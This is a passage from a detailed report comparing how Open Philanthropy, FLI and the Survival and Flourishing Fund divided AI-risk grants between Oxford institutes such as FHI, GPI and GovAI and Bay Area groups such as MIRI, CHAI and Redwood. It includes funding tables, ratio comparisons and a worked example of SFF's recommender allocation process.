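MIRI, CFAR and the two Berkeley researchers received $804,000 between them, less than half of FHI's total. But without the $1.5 million for the centre, FHI would have received $227,000, less than a third of the Bay Area total. Oxford and Cambridge were to run the centre jointly, so some of that money may have been spent in Cambridge. The Bay Area total does not include Stanford, which received five awards worth another $770,000.

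The published awards add up to $6.7 million, about $400,000 less than the $7.1 million total FLI gives. FLI doesn't explain the gap. In 2015, FLI paid out only about $2.6 million in research grants, which was 89 percent of the $2.9 million it spent that year. Most of those payments were first instalments.

Musk, Moskovitz and Tuna were living in California at the time, so under the donor rule FHI's $1.73 million counts as going from California to Oxford, and the awards to MIRI, CFAR and Berkeley count as staying in California. But FLI organized the selection from Boston, and the money passed through a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation.

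The same round mattered much more to FHI's budget than to MIRI's. Grants could run for up to three years. If FHI's awards were spread evenly over three years, they brought in a little under £400,000 a year, about as much as the sources in Sandberg's split had provided in an average year. On the same assumption, MIRI's two awards would have come to about $100,000 a year, or 6 percent of its 2015 contributions. MIRI could have managed without them. FHI could presumably have survived without its awards too, with the European money on its way, but it would have been noticeably smaller.

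### Separate money, shared ideas

Until mid-2015, then, the two sides had largely separate finances. Tallinn may have been an exception, but he could not have been a large one on the Oxford side. The round that July changed this only in part, because it was a single competition and roughly three-fifths of the money went to recipients outside the table above.

The two sides had been close for much longer. In 2006 FHI helped start a blog called Overcoming Bias, from which LessWrong later grew. Yudkowsky spoke at FHI's conference on global catastrophic risks in 2008. Sandberg's report has a photograph of people from FHI and MIRI discussing their plans over breakfast in December 2012. At the time, the Martin School was FHI's main funder, and MIRI relied on gifts from Thiel and other individuals.

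FHI and MIRI resembled each other intellectually before they shared donors, so it is difficult to argue that shared donors created the resemblance. The timing better fits selection, in which donors who already worried about AI found two groups that shared the worry and funded both. Later donors, who had far more money, could still have made the two groups more alike or kept them from diverging.

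## How much did Open Philanthropy give to Oxford and to the Bay Area?

Open Philanthropy's published awards to the Oxford institutes total $38.9 million. Its larger awards to MIRI, CHAI, Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety total about $64.1 million, 1.6 times as much. Nearly all of this money came from Moskovitz and Tuna, so under the donor rule only the Oxford awards count as transatlantic.

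The ratio of Oxford to Bay Area funding depends heavily on what one includes. GovAI left the university halfway through the period, OpenAI received more from one award than FHI did from all of its awards, and FHI never spent a large part of its biggest grant.

### The Oxford awards

Open Philanthropy lists eight awards to FHI, worth $20.4 million, and six to GPI, worth $17.6 million. It also recommended £323,646 to the University of Oxford for research on the global politics of AI, which Dafoe was to lead at FHI. That gift belongs with FHI's awards, but a search for FHI's name would miss it because the payee was the university.

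| Date | Recipient and purpose | Award |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | FHI, hiring a biosecurity researcher | $115,652 |
| 2017 | FHI, general support | $1,995,425 |
| February 2018 | GPI, general support | $3,112,969 |
| About 2018 | FHI, Dafoe's research on AI politics | $429,770 |
| July 2018 | FHI, work on global catastrophic risks | $12,250,810 |
| 2018–2021 | FHI, new doctoral positions | $939,263 |
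| 2018–2021 | FHI, Research Scholars Programme | $1,586,224 |
| April 2020 | GPI, general support | $3,298,715 |
| 2020 | GovAI, visiting researchers | $450,000 |
| 2021 | FHI, Research Scholars Programme | $3,121,861 |
| June 2021 | GPI, general support | $3,333,997 |
| 2021 | FHI, survey of economists | $30,000 |
| November 2021 | FHI, administration and operations | $400,000 |
| August 2022 | GPI, general support | $2,296,001 |
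| February 2023 | GPI, general support | $2,506,291 |
| October 2023 | GPI, operating costs | $3,078,461 |
| | **Total** | **$38,945,439** |

Some of the dates are inferences. Open Philanthropy lists its awards from newest to oldest, so an award's position narrows its date to a range of years even when there is no other evidence. The most likely year for the Dafoe gift is 2018, since it followed a 2017 award for the same work, made while he was at Yale.

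A few of these awards could overlap. Open Philanthropy says the 2017 general support "conceptually encompasses" the 2016 biosecurity award, but that seems to mean only that a single written case covers both. The doctoral positions and the first Research Scholars award are more likely to overlap with the July 2018 award, which paid for similar things and which Open Philanthropy revised five times. Each has its own entry, so they are probably additional. If the 2018 figure already included both, the Oxford total would fall by $2.5 million to $36.4 million.

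The table counts GPI's last two awards separately. They also look like possible duplicates, since they came only eight months apart, but Good Ventures' *Global Priorities Institute — General Support (October 2023)* describes the second as following the February support.

### GovAI after the university

For GovAI, the table above stops when it left the university in 2021, since nobody seems to have published a date for its leaving the city. The later awards get a table of their own:

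| Date | Purpose | Award |
|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | Building the field of AI governance | $2,537,600 |
| 2021–2023 | Workshop on computing power | $50,532 |
| 2021–2023 | Research assistant | $19,200 |
| May 2023 | General support | $3,000,000 |
| October 2024 | General support | $2,500,000 |
| November 2024 | General support, two awards | $1,000,000 |
| February 2025 | Building the field | $441,613 |
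| February 2025 | General support, two awards | $2,995,207 |
| June 2025 | General support | $2,800,000 |
| | **Total** | **$15,344,152** |

This total is probably too low. Good Ventures' *GovAI — General Support (June 2025)* says the June award follows one in May 2025, but the list under GovAI includes neither.

The dates can also mislead. Good Ventures' *Centre for the Governance of AI — General Support (2023)*, last updated in July 2024, lists $3 million. An earlier version from Open Philanthropy, updated in March 2024, lists $1.5 million for the same award. So at least half of the "May 2023" money was decided on in 2024.

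Open Philanthropy's recorded grants to GovAI total 34 times as much after it left the university as before, but this ratio overstates the increase because the earlier total leaves out money GovAI received through FHI. Part of FHI's 2017 general support and one of the largest parts of the July 2018 award paid for GovAI while it was a programme inside FHI. Nobody has published how much of either went to GovAI.

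The later money mostly came as general support. The field-building award of February 2025 was also broad. Good Ventures' *GovAI — AI Governance Field-building (February 2025)* lists its purposes as research and training newcomers, which make up most of what GovAI does. Of the $1 million awarded in November 2024, $600,000 had a three-year term, according to Longterm Wiki's *GovAI — General Support (November 2024)*.

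### What happened to FHI's £13.4 million

FHI's July 2018 award makes up almost a third of the Oxford total. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — Work on Global Catastrophic Risks* announces a series of awards "totaling up to £13,428,434" over three years. It says Open Philanthropy has committed $12,250,810, with the rest conditional on successful hiring.

The maximum is in pounds and the firm commitments are in dollars, so the two numbers look closer than they are. At the exchange rate of the Dafoe gift, about $1.33 to the pound, the maximum was worth $17.8 million. Open Philanthropy had firmly promised a little under 70 percent of that and held back more than $5 million. The exact share is uncertain because it made the commitments on several dates, at different exchange rates.

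The third figure is the amount FHI spent, which nobody has published. Sandberg writes that "a large part of this grant would remain unspent" and blames the faculty's limited capacity for hiring and then its hiring freezes. But he puts the grant at £13.3 million, which is close to the announced maximum, so the unspent part could be mainly the £4 million or so that Open Philanthropy never committed, or it could also include much of the committed money.

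Open Philanthropy last revised its figure in January 2021, six months before the three years ended, so the figure would not reflect any money that FHI returned or left unused at the end.

The award was very large for FHI, whose income and spending were about £1 million a year in early 2017. The maximum would have added almost £4.5 million a year, and the committed part alone roughly £3 million. Sandberg says it was the largest donation Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy had ever received at the time. Growing that quickly would have been difficult even under a much more accommodating employer than Oxford.

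The university was slow even with small sums. After both the funder and the university had approved one small grant, it took reading and writing 308 emails to get the money into FHI's account. The institute's administrators jokingly made that amount of work a unit called "the Oxford".

Sandberg also attributes FHI's expansion to "generous and unrestricted funding", which describes the 2017 grant better than the 2018 one, which was for named purposes. The largest parts of the 2018 grant were for a training programme led by Cotton-Barratt, biosecurity researchers and the AI governance programme. Some was also for "macrostrategy", FHI's word for working out how the very long run should affect priorities now. The training programme became the Research Scholars Programme, which gave young researchers two years at the institute. By just before the pandemic, FHI had grown to around 40 staff.

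The last award to FHI came in November 2021, more than two years before it closed. Open Philanthropy published no reason for stopping, though the faculty's freeze is an obvious possible reason. The freeze began in 2020 but does not seem to have blocked all awards, because Open Philanthropy awarded $3.6 million in 2021, most of it through the university.

### Why Open Philanthropy chose FHI and GPI

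Open Philanthropy's fullest public explanation of a grant to an Oxford institute is for FHI's 2017 general support. Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended £1,620,452, of which FHI planned to put £1 million into its reserves and use the rest to hire junior staff. Most of FHI's income came from academic grants, which arrive irregularly. With £327,000 in unrestricted reserves, FHI could hardly offer someone a job while waiting to hear about a grant application, but the added £1 million would bring its reserves to about £1.3 million, which was enough to do so.

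Bostrom's work was a large part of the case for the grant. Nick Beckstead, who investigated it, saw Bostrom as unusually original and considered his 2014 book *Superintelligence* the best strategic analysis yet of the risks from advanced AI. FHI was also working with DeepMind on technical research, and Open Philanthropy knew of no other group with a comparable record on the strategic questions.

The same document lists several doubts. The junior researchers had little senior guidance, and FHI had little experience of policy and limited skill in machine learning and biotechnology. The most awkward doubt followed from the praise. If a substantial fraction of the best work was Bostrom's, and he already had funding, then more money for everyone else might achieve much less. Open Philanthropy expected the returns to scale "strongly sublinearly", meaning that doubling the money would produce well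 under twice the benefit.

Sixteen months later, Open Philanthropy announced an award with a maximum eight times as high. Two of the largest parts of the award seem to address the doubts, since they paid for structured training and more biosecurity researchers. Open Philanthropy did not say whether its earlier funding had produced better results than it feared.

Open Philanthropy said it made its first award to GPI because of its interest in supporting effective altruism, and did not present it as a grant about AI. The award was to pay for three early-career researchers in philosophy or economics, two operations staff, a bigger office, visitors and seminars. Open Philanthropy filed GPI's first three awards under "Other Areas" and only the three from 2022 and 2023 under global catastrophic risks.

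### The Bay Area awards

| Date | Recipient and purpose | Award |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | MIRI, general support | $500,000 |
| 2016 | CHAI, founding support | about $5,560,000 |
| October 2017 | MIRI, general support | $3,750,000 |
| June 2018 | MIRI, retraining programmers | $150,000 |
| February 2019 | MIRI, general support | $2,652,500 |
| 2020 | MIRI, general support | $7,703,750 |
| 2021 | CHAI, renewal | about $11,360,000 |
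| 2021 | Redwood Research, four awards | $9,420,000 |
| August 2022 | Redwood Research, general support | $10,700,000 |
| November 2022 | Center for AI Safety, general support | $5,160,000 |
| About 2023 | Redwood Research, general support | $5,300,000 |
| October 2023 | Center for AI Safety, exit grant | $1,866,559 |
| | **Total** | **about $64.1 million** |

The Bay Area total is a minimum. It omits CFAR, Lightcone, BERI, ARC and METR, some of which Open Philanthropy also funded, and smaller awards to CHAI. It also omits an April 2023 award to the Center for AI Safety, which Longterm Wiki's *Center for AI Safety — Exit Grant (October 2023)* mentions without an amount. If the missing awards came to $14 million, the Bay Area total would be twice Oxford's.

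Open Philanthropy's four general-support awards to MIRI come to $14.6 million, and a smaller award brings the total to $14.8 million. According to Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — AI Safety Retraining Program*, the smaller award paid stipends to programmers considering a move into AI safety. MIRI's donor list, which runs to April 2026, shows $15.9 million from Open Philanthropy. The $1.1 million difference might be matching money or awards missing from the table, but either way Open Philanthropy has given MIRI little, if anything, since 2020.

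Open Philanthropy gave Redwood Research $25.4 million within about two years, which is more than it gave FHI in total. It called Redwood "a new research institution" when it described the first four grants. Open Philanthropy said the August 2022 award was meant to last 18 months, so it was worth about $7 million a year. The published reasons for the grants, including the last $5.3 million, are only a sentence or two on what Redwood does, while Open Philanthropy published pages of argument for FHI's much smaller 2017 grant.

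Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* explains its reasons just as briefly. Less than a year after that award, the Center for AI Safety got an "exit grant", a final award meant to cover about a year of operations while it found other donors. The entry doesn't explain why the funding was ending.

### Doubts about MIRI

Open Philanthropy's first grant to MIRI, for $500,000, was unusual because Open Philanthropy made it "despite strong reservations about MIRI's research", according to Good Ventures. MIRI had little research to judge at the time. Open Philanthropy dates MIRI's shift to technical work to 2013; before that, MIRI had mainly been explaining AI risk to others.

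In its main research programme, agent foundations, MIRI tried to work out mathematically how an ideal reasoner should behave, hoping this would help people build safe ones. According to an abstract of *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General support (2016)*, Open Philanthropy's technical advisers saw less promise in this than in other approaches. They thought it unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data. Today's leading AI systems are built this way, which makes the objection look stronger now.

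According to the same abstract, Open Philanthropy funded MIRI because MIRI's research might improve and because it had been early to explain why an AI's goals might diverge from ours. Open Philanthropy deliberately limited the size of the grant. It had made few grants in the field, and a large one might have looked like an endorsement of MIRI's whole approach.

In October 2017, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. It says the increase came sooner than it had expected, and gives two main reasons. One was a very positive review of MIRI's work on logical induction, a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or disproved. The reviewer was a machine learning researcher interested in AI safety whom both the wider field and at least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisers considered outstanding. Open Philanthropy had not previously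 found anyone who fitted that description and was similarly excited about MIRI.

The other reason was that Open Philanthropy had by then made several more grants in the field, so a larger one to MIRI would send less of a signal. That alone could have made MIRI look like a better grant in 2017 than in 2016, even if the quality of its work had not changed.

One review is also weak support for a sevenfold increase, and Open Philanthropy seems to have known this, since it wrote that it would not generally make a comparable grant on this basis alone. The opinions of most of its advisers still left it sceptical. It had become more convinced of a weaker claim, that the research had "a nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable because it was so different from everyone else's. That is a reasonable basis for a speculative grant, but only a weak endorsement of the research.

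Open Philanthropy now aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget. The grant came to $1.25 million a year, equal to 54 percent of the $2.3 million in contributions that MIRI received in 2016.

Open Philanthropy's explanations for its grants get much shorter after 2017. Its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* says the pros and cons were basically the same as before and that a committee had set the amount by combining its members' judgments. Open Philanthropy used almost the same words in 2020 for its grants of $7.7 million to MIRI and $450,000 to GovAI. The $7.7 million was its largest award to MIRI and 15 times the first. The published record contains no new argument for it after 2017, though the committee may well have had one.

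Open Philanthropy praised FHI researchers for values aligned with effective altruism and counted "value alignment with us" among MIRI's strengths. This is direct evidence of selection, because the funder says it preferred people who already shared its aims. But the write-ups give the donor's account, and staff at both institutes reviewed them before publication, so they would not show what a recipient privately thought the donor wanted to hear.

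### OpenAI and Effective Ventures

In 2017 Open Philanthropy also awarded OpenAI $30 million over three years, twice MIRI's lifetime total and 15 times what FHI received that year. The award came with a seat on OpenAI's board, so Open Philanthropy was paying for more than research. The Bay Area total excludes this award, but it is reported here because it made up a large part of Open Philanthropy's AI funding.

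Effective Ventures (EV) creates the opposite problem, because adding its awards to Oxford's would count a great deal of money for websites, conferences and community projects whose users live all over the world. It would also count the money for Wytham Abbey, a manor house near Oxford used for events. In December 2022 Open Philanthropy gave EV's British charity $11.4 million in general support. If all of EV's awards were counted as Oxford's, about $25 million would erase the Bay Area's lead in the two main tables, and this award alone is nearly half of that.

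### How the balance changed

The last column gives the result if GovAI still counts as Oxford after leaving the university:

| Period | Oxford institutes | Bay Area organizations | Bay Area dollars per Oxford dollar | The same, with later GovAI awards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–2017 | $2.1 million | $9.8 million | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| 2018–2021 | $29.0 million | $31.3 million | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 2022–2023 | $7.9 million | $23.0 million | 2.9 | 2.1 |
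| 2016–2023 | $38.9 million | $64.1 million | 1.6 | 1.4 |

In the first period, the Bay Area's lead comes mostly from funding for the founding of CHAI. The ratio of Bay Area to Oxford funding is 2.0 without CHAI and almost 19 if OpenAI is included. From 2018 to 2021 the two sides received nearly equal amounts, but without FHI's July 2018 award the ratio rises to 1.9.

After 2021, funding to Oxford and the Bay Area diverged again. Open Philanthropy stopped making awards to FHI, while Redwood and the Center for AI Safety, both still new, could hire as fast as they found people. Open Philanthropy continued its awards to GPI and increased those to GovAI, so the divergence does not show that it had changed its mind about Oxford.

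Over the whole period, each separate line has this effect:

| What is counted | Oxford | Bay Area | Bay Area dollars per Oxford dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two main tables | $38.9 million | $64.1 million | 1.6 |
| Without CHAI | $38.9 million | $47.2 million | 1.2 |
| With GovAI's awards to June 2025 | $54.3 million | $64.1 million | 1.2 |
| With EV's December 2022 award | $50.4 million | $64.1 million | 1.3 |
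| With OpenAI | $38.9 million | $94.1 million | 2.4 |
| With GovAI, EV and OpenAI | $65.7 million | $94.1 million | 1.4 |

The Bay Area received more in every row, but not much more in most of them. The ratio is above two only when OpenAI is included. Counting only what FHI spent would widen the gap a little. If it spent only half of the $12.25 million, the ratio in the first row would be 2.0.

The ratio is much more lopsided if we count only the awards Open Philanthropy files under the focus area "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", as a reader interested in AI might sensibly do. For the Oxford institutes, those are FHI's 2017 general support, the Dafoe gift and GovAI's 2020 award, which total $2.9 million, about 7 percent of the Oxford money. The Bay Area organizations in the table worked almost entirely on AI, so the ratio of Bay Area to Oxford money becomes 22 to 1.

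That figure is badly misleading because FHI's $12.25 million award is listed under global catastrophic risks, even though much of it was for AI. The true AI share of the Oxford money is between 7 percent and all of it, though GPI's funding alone makes the upper end implausible. A fair comparison of AI research would therefore favour the Bay Area by more than 1.6 to 1, but the records don't show by how much.

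### Who in Oxford gets the money now

FHI and GPI have both closed, GPI 21 months after its last recorded award. Among their successors, GovAI has received the most, with $9.7 million from October 2024 to June 2025. Longterm Wiki's *GovAI — General Support (February 2025)* describes $3 million of this as support for research and for building a community of researchers. The money still goes from the US to the UK, whether GovAI's staff are now in Oxford or London.

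Inside the university, the main recipient is the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which belongs to the same Martin School that paid for FHI's first years. The initiative names Robert Trager, a specialist in international relations, and Michael Osborne, a machine learning researcher, as its leaders. In March 2025 Open Philanthropy recommended £4,251,555 over four years for a programme there on technical AI governance, which uses technical analysis to help people govern AI. The money will support postgraduates, postdoctoral researchers and visiting faculty, according to Good Ventures' *University of Oxford — Oxford AI Governance Initiative*.

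The award is worth a little over £1 million a year, which is about the size of FHI's entire budget in early 2017 and around a third of what Open Philanthropy had committed to FHI for each year from 2018. In addition to the award, Open Philanthropy gave BERI $35,000 for the Initiative's research. The Oxford Martin School's *Governing AI for the public good* (2026) describes the Initiative as helping governments and institutions respond to advanced AI, a narrower and more practical purpose than any FHI would have claimed.

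Smaller awards went to people elsewhere in the university. Good Ventures' *University of Oxford — LLM Research Replication* records $622,167 in September 2024 for a test, led by Jakob Foerster, of whether language models can reproduce results from scientific papers. The grant followed an open call for proposals. Open Philanthropy's *University of Oxford — AI Cybersecurity Project* describes a $264,666 grant for work at the Blavatnik School of Government on protecting advanced AI systems from theft. The Oxford AI Safety Initiative received $30,520, which Good Ventures says was for access to a shared office.

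Including the Martin School's money, these awards total $6.4 million. Later grants to GovAI bring the total for AI risk and related work in or from Oxford since 2016 to about $61 million.

Awards listed under the University of Oxford's name are a poor guide to AI risk funding there. Open Philanthropy lists two awards to the university for malaria vaccines, which total $9.0 million, more than all the recent AI awards above. Longterm Wiki's *University of Oxford — New Office for Effective Altruism Organizations* lists another $776,271 from February 2020. FHI may have benefited from this award, since it moved to a new building during the pandemic, but adding the whole sum to Oxford's total would leave the ratio at 1.6.

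It is less clear who mainly funds Forethought, an Oxford nonprofit that studies how society might get through the arrival of superintelligent AI. Its subject makes it one of FHI's closest heirs. Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) asked for $3.9 million to expand and said the organization had enough for its basic budget until mid-December 2026. Forethought takes donations from employees of AI companies, and its director of operations said in a discussion of *Forethought has room for more funding* that it was watching what share of its funding they provided. None of the Open Philanthropy or Coefficient Giving awards counted here went to Forethought, but that is weak evidence about who its main funders are.

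The tables contain no award under the name Coefficient Giving. The latest award listed went to GovAI in June 2025, and any later ones may be unpublished or harder to trace. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, an overview of funders on the Effective Altruism Forum, also relies on Coefficient Giving's public grants and has no total for the rest.

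## How much did Jaan Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Fund give to each side?

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) grant table lists about $37.0 million for the Bay Area organizations from 2019 to 2026. The Oxford institutes' total is about $1.3 million, including a $252,000 recommendation for GPI that is no longer in the table. The ratio is 29 to 1, compared with 1.6 to 1 for Open Philanthropy. Most of the money on both sides came from Tallinn.

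Much of the difference is due to timing. FHI's last grant in the table is from early 2021, and most of the Bay Area money came later. In rounds through the end of 2021, the ratio was about 7.6 to 1.

### From BERI to SFF

Before SFF existed, Tallinn gave money to BERI, which ran a programme of grants to other organizations. Andrew Critch, a CHAI researcher who had co-founded BERI, set up SFF with Tallinn's support. SFF's first money was a grant of about $2 million from BERI in 2019. BERI was acting as a grantmaker here, whereas it later became an intermediary for FHI.

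SFF doesn't say how much Tallinn had given BERI altogether. The totals below start with SFF's first round, so they leave out anything BERI passed on to Oxford or Berkeley from his earlier gifts.

In its two rounds of 2019, SFF recommended $1.8 million in grants, nearly the whole starting grant. CFAR and LessWrong received $520,000 of that $1.8 million, and the Oxford institutes received nothing. By the end of 2020, SFF had recommended $2.9 million from its own account, so either the account had received more money or some of the grants had fallen through. Meanwhile, Tallinn and McCaleb had begun funding grants under their own names. SFF's account does not appear as a source after 2020, and SFF has since mainly organized the selection of grants that other people fund.

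### How recommenders divide the money

SFF calls its method the S-Process, short for "Simulation Process". The assessors, or recommenders, numbered six in the second half of 2023 and twelve in 2025. The clearest official account of what they do is from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023), and it goes roughly like this:

1. Each recommender estimates how much good the next dollar would do at each applicant, depending on how much the applicant already has. The estimate can be a simple line, with one number for the value of the first dollar and another for the amount at which more money would be useless.
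2. The donor makes similar estimates about the recommenders, stating how valuable it would be to let each of them allocate another dollar.
3. An algorithm lets the recommenders take turns. On each turn, a recommender's money goes wherever that person's own estimates say it would do the most good, given what everyone has allocated so far.
4. The recommenders look at the result, vote on which disagreements to discuss, and change their estimates. The algorithm runs again, and this continues until the last meeting.
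5. The donor can adjust the final amounts.

Suppose that a donor has $400,000 for two applicants, a lab in Oxford and a lab in Berkeley, and has appointed two recommenders, Ruth and Omar. They score each successive $100,000 as follows:

| Money for the lab | Ruth's score | Omar's score |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford, first $100,000 | 10 | 1 |
| Oxford, second $100,000 | 6 | 0 |
| Oxford, third $100,000 | 2 | 0 |
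| Berkeley, first $100,000 | 4 | 8 |
| Berkeley, second $100,000 | 3 | 6 |
| Berkeley, third $100,000 | 1 | 4 |

If the donor trusts Ruth and Omar equally, they get two turns each. Ruth goes first and gives $100,000 to Oxford, because she scores Oxford's first $100,000 at 10 and Berkeley's at 4. Omar gives $100,000 to Berkeley. On her second turn, Ruth chooses Oxford again, because she scores its second $100,000 at 6 and Berkeley's second at 3. Omar chooses Berkeley again, so each lab ends up with $200,000.

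Now suppose the donor trusts Omar more and gives him three of the four turns. With her one turn, Ruth gives $100,000 to Oxford, while Omar gives $300,000 to Berkeley. The Oxford lab has lost half its grant, although nobody's opinion of it has changed.

If Ruth gets three turns instead, the labs still get $200,000 each. She gives Oxford a total of $200,000 over her first two turns, and Omar gives Berkeley $100,000. On her last turn, she scores another $100,000 for Oxford at 2 and another $100,000 for Berkeley at 3, so she chooses Berkeley. A recommender with more money to allocate will eventually fund her second choices.

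The Oxford lab gets money in all three cases, though Omar thinks the money would do almost no good there. A committee that had to agree on every grant would probably have turned the lab down. SFF says it designed the process to favour applicants that at least one recommender is excited about over those that everyone finds acceptable. Omar also can't gain anything by exaggerating, because if he multiplied all his scores by ten, he would make the same choices and have the same number of turns.

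In the real process, the number of turns doesn't have to be fixed in advance as it is in the example, because the donor's trust in a recommender can fall as that recommender allocates more.

### The donor's part

Tallinn can therefore affect the result without scoring any applicant himself, because he sets how much money each recommender allocates and can change the final amounts. He can also give money outside the process. In 2023 he gave $1 million to Max Tegmark's research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology before the recommenders had finished, and they later recommended $223,000. SFF says its donors may make grants the process didn't endorse.

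The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) shows how much the donor's trust matters. SFF divided the recommenders into a main group of six and two groups of three, one focused on fairness and the other on freedom. It also created an artificial recommender, whose estimates were the average of everyone else's.

| Recommenders | SFF's estimate beforehand | Recommended |
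|---|---|---|
| Main Track | $6–12 million | $14.97 million |
| Freedom Track | $2–4 million | $13.99 million |
| Fairness Track | $2–4 million | $1.80 million |
| Average of all recommenders | not given | $3.58 million |

The Freedom and Fairness Tracks started with the same estimated allocation, but the Freedom Track allocated almost eight times as much as the Fairness Track. Tallinn evidently decided during the round to defer far more to the Freedom Track.

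This mattered a great deal to MIRI, which got $1,561,000 of its $1,607,000 from the Freedom Track. Lightcone got $1,245,000 of its $1,311,000 from the Main Track. GovAI got nothing from the Main Track, $7,000 from the Freedom Track, $318,000 from the Fairness Track and $431,000 from the artificial recommender. Its support may have been broad but moderate, since averaging can help an applicant whom many people like but few rank first.

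A recommender who strongly objects to a grant can publicly disown it, and SFF marks the grant with an asterisk. The asterisk doesn't block the grant. In 2025 the company Ovelle Bio received a recommendation of $667,000 despite two asterisks.

Some of the grants in SFF's table did not go through the S-Process. A separate Initiative Committee made about $16.6 million of grants from Tallinn in 2024. Lightcone and the Center for AI Safety received $3.2 million of this, and the Oxford institutes received nothing.

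### The totals

The amounts below cover every round in the table, from 2019 to the main round of 2026, and all of SFF's donors:

| Recipient | Years with grants | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| FHI | 2020–2021 | $743,000 |
| GovAI, while at the university | 2021 | $270,000 |
| GPI | 2024 | $252,000 |
| **Oxford institutes** | | **$1,265,000** |
| Lightcone, including LessWrong | 2019–2026 | $13,194,500 |
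| ARC and METR | 2022–2026 | $8,576,000 |
| Center for AI Safety | 2023–2026 | $4,180,000 |
| CHAI | 2020–2023 | $2,974,000 |
| MIRI | 2020–2025 | $2,544,000 |
| Redwood Research | 2022–2023 | $2,372,000 |
| CFAR | 2019–2026 | $2,176,000 |
| BERI, for itself | 2020–2026 | $982,000 |
| **Bay Area organizations** | | **$36,998,500** |

Lightcone received ten times as much as the three Oxford institutes combined. It has been the most regular recipient, with at least one grant every year. CHAI's total includes $898,000 for the work of Critch, who had helped set up both SFF and BERI.

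Tallinn gave about $32.8 million of the Bay Area total, counting the early grants from SFF's own account as his. Moskovitz gave $3.3 million, all of it in 2026, and McCaleb and a few others gave the rest. On the Oxford side, Tallinn gave about $1.0 million and McCaleb gave $34,000. Another $218,000, for FHI's Research Scholars Programme, came from a source that SFF lists only as "SAF".

The Bay Area total leaves out projects that used one of these organizations as a receiving charity. For example, MIRI received $1.7 million on behalf of AI Impacts, which makes forecasts about AI. The total also leaves out the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a separate body that received $3.8 million. Effective Ventures (EV) again has its own line. SFF recommended about $1.3 million for the Centre for Effective Altruism, Wytham Abbey and the careers adviser 80,000 Hours. It also recommended $3.5 million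 for two funds that pass the money on as grants, most of it for the Long-Term Future Fund.

### GPI's $252,000

SFF recommended the $252,000 for GPI in its 2024 round, with the University of Oxford as the payee. The grant is missing from the current table and probably fell through. SFF had warned that this could happen, and GPI has since closed.

Other 2024 entries seem to have changed after the round. The recommendations included $365,000 for Cornell University, but the table now lists $365,000 for Professor Emma Pierson at Berkeley and nothing for Cornell that year. The grant apparently moved with Pierson from Cornell to Berkeley, which suggests that SFF updates the table when a grant changes. If so, GPI's absence from the table is better evidence of what happened than the original recommendation.

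The totals count awards, so they include the $252,000. Without it, SFF's support for the Oxford institutes would total $1,013,000, all of it given to FHI and GovAI in 2020 and 2021.

### How far to trust 29 to 1

The Oxford total is so small that minor decisions about what to include have a large effect on the ratio:

| What is counted | Oxford | Bay Area | Bay Area dollars per Oxford dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
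| The main totals | $1.27 million | $37.0 million | 29 |
| Without GPI's missing grant | $1.01 million | $37.0 million | 37 |
| Only the rounds of 2019–2021 | $1.01 million | $7.7 million | 7.6 |
| Without Moskovitz's money and matching pledges | $1.27 million | $28.7 million | 23 |
| With the Center for AI Safety Action Fund | $1.27 million | $40.8 million | 32 |
| With GovAI's grants after it left the university | $3.56 million | $37.0 million | 10 |
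| With those grants and three other Oxford groups | $6.78 million | $37.0 million | 5.5 |

The 2019–2021 row is the fairest comparison of how SFF treated the two sides, because all three Oxford institutes were still open and Redwood, ARC and METR had not yet received anything. Even in that period, SFF's ratio was 7.6 to 1, much more lopsided than Open Philanthropy's 1.1 to 1 for 2018–2021.

One reason may be that organizations generally have to apply for SFF's money, whereas Open Philanthropy's staff usually look for recipients themselves. FHI was under a hiring freeze and could not easily have used a large grant, so it may not have asked for one. SFF doesn't list the applicants it turned down, so it's impossible to tell whether SFF had little interest in Oxford or received few requests from there.

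SFF's recommenders may also have been more interested in funding a community than academic institutes. Lightcone and CFAR, which mostly provide a forum, a campus and workshops, received $4.3 million between them in those three years, 57 percent of the Bay Area total. Open Philanthropy's published reasons for its Oxford grants, by contrast, focus on research.

The last row of the table adds the Oxford China Policy Lab ($2.8 million), the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative ($311,000) and Forethought ($103,000). This row tilts the comparison slightly towards Oxford, because it includes the newer Oxford groups but not the many newer Bay Area ones. Still, it shows that SFF did not lose interest in Oxford when FHI closed. SFF has given more than twice as much to the China lab as to FHI, GPI and the university-era GovAI combined.

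### The 2025 and 2026 rounds

In 2025 SFF recommended $34.33 million in grants, well above its estimate of $10–20 million. About $29 million of this was for AI, judging by an unofficial classification of the recipients' recent work. Another $2.6 million or so was for protection against biological threats.

The Bay Area organizations got $3.8 million of the round, about twice the $1.9 million that went to GovAI and the three other Oxford groups. The Macrostrategy Research Initiative, which Bostrom founded after FHI, got another $60,000.

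Some of this money consists of matching pledges, which SFF introduced in 2025 and which Tallinn pays only if the recipient raises money elsewhere. Many recent grants are listed with two amounts, and the second is the matching pledge. GovAI had already received $60,000 during the round, and the other $696,000 was a pledge. To collect all of it, GovAI would have to raise $696,000 from others if Tallinn matched donations one for one, or $232,000 if he gave three dollars for every dollar raised.

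Pledges made up $9.7 million of the 2025 round, or 28 percent. Applicants who agreed to take a pledge got a higher evaluation, because the algorithm credited them for the outside money they would have to attract. SFF wanted the scheme to bring in more donors and make recipients more independent of its process. The scheme could therefore reduce dependence on Tallinn, though it also gives him some influence over how a charity spends its time.

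The main 2026 round was much bigger. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expects to distribute $63.64 million, more than twice the top of its estimate. The individual grants add up to roughly $34 million from Tallinn and $29 million from Moskovitz. Tallinn's share was about what he gave in 2025, so nearly all the growth came from Moskovitz.

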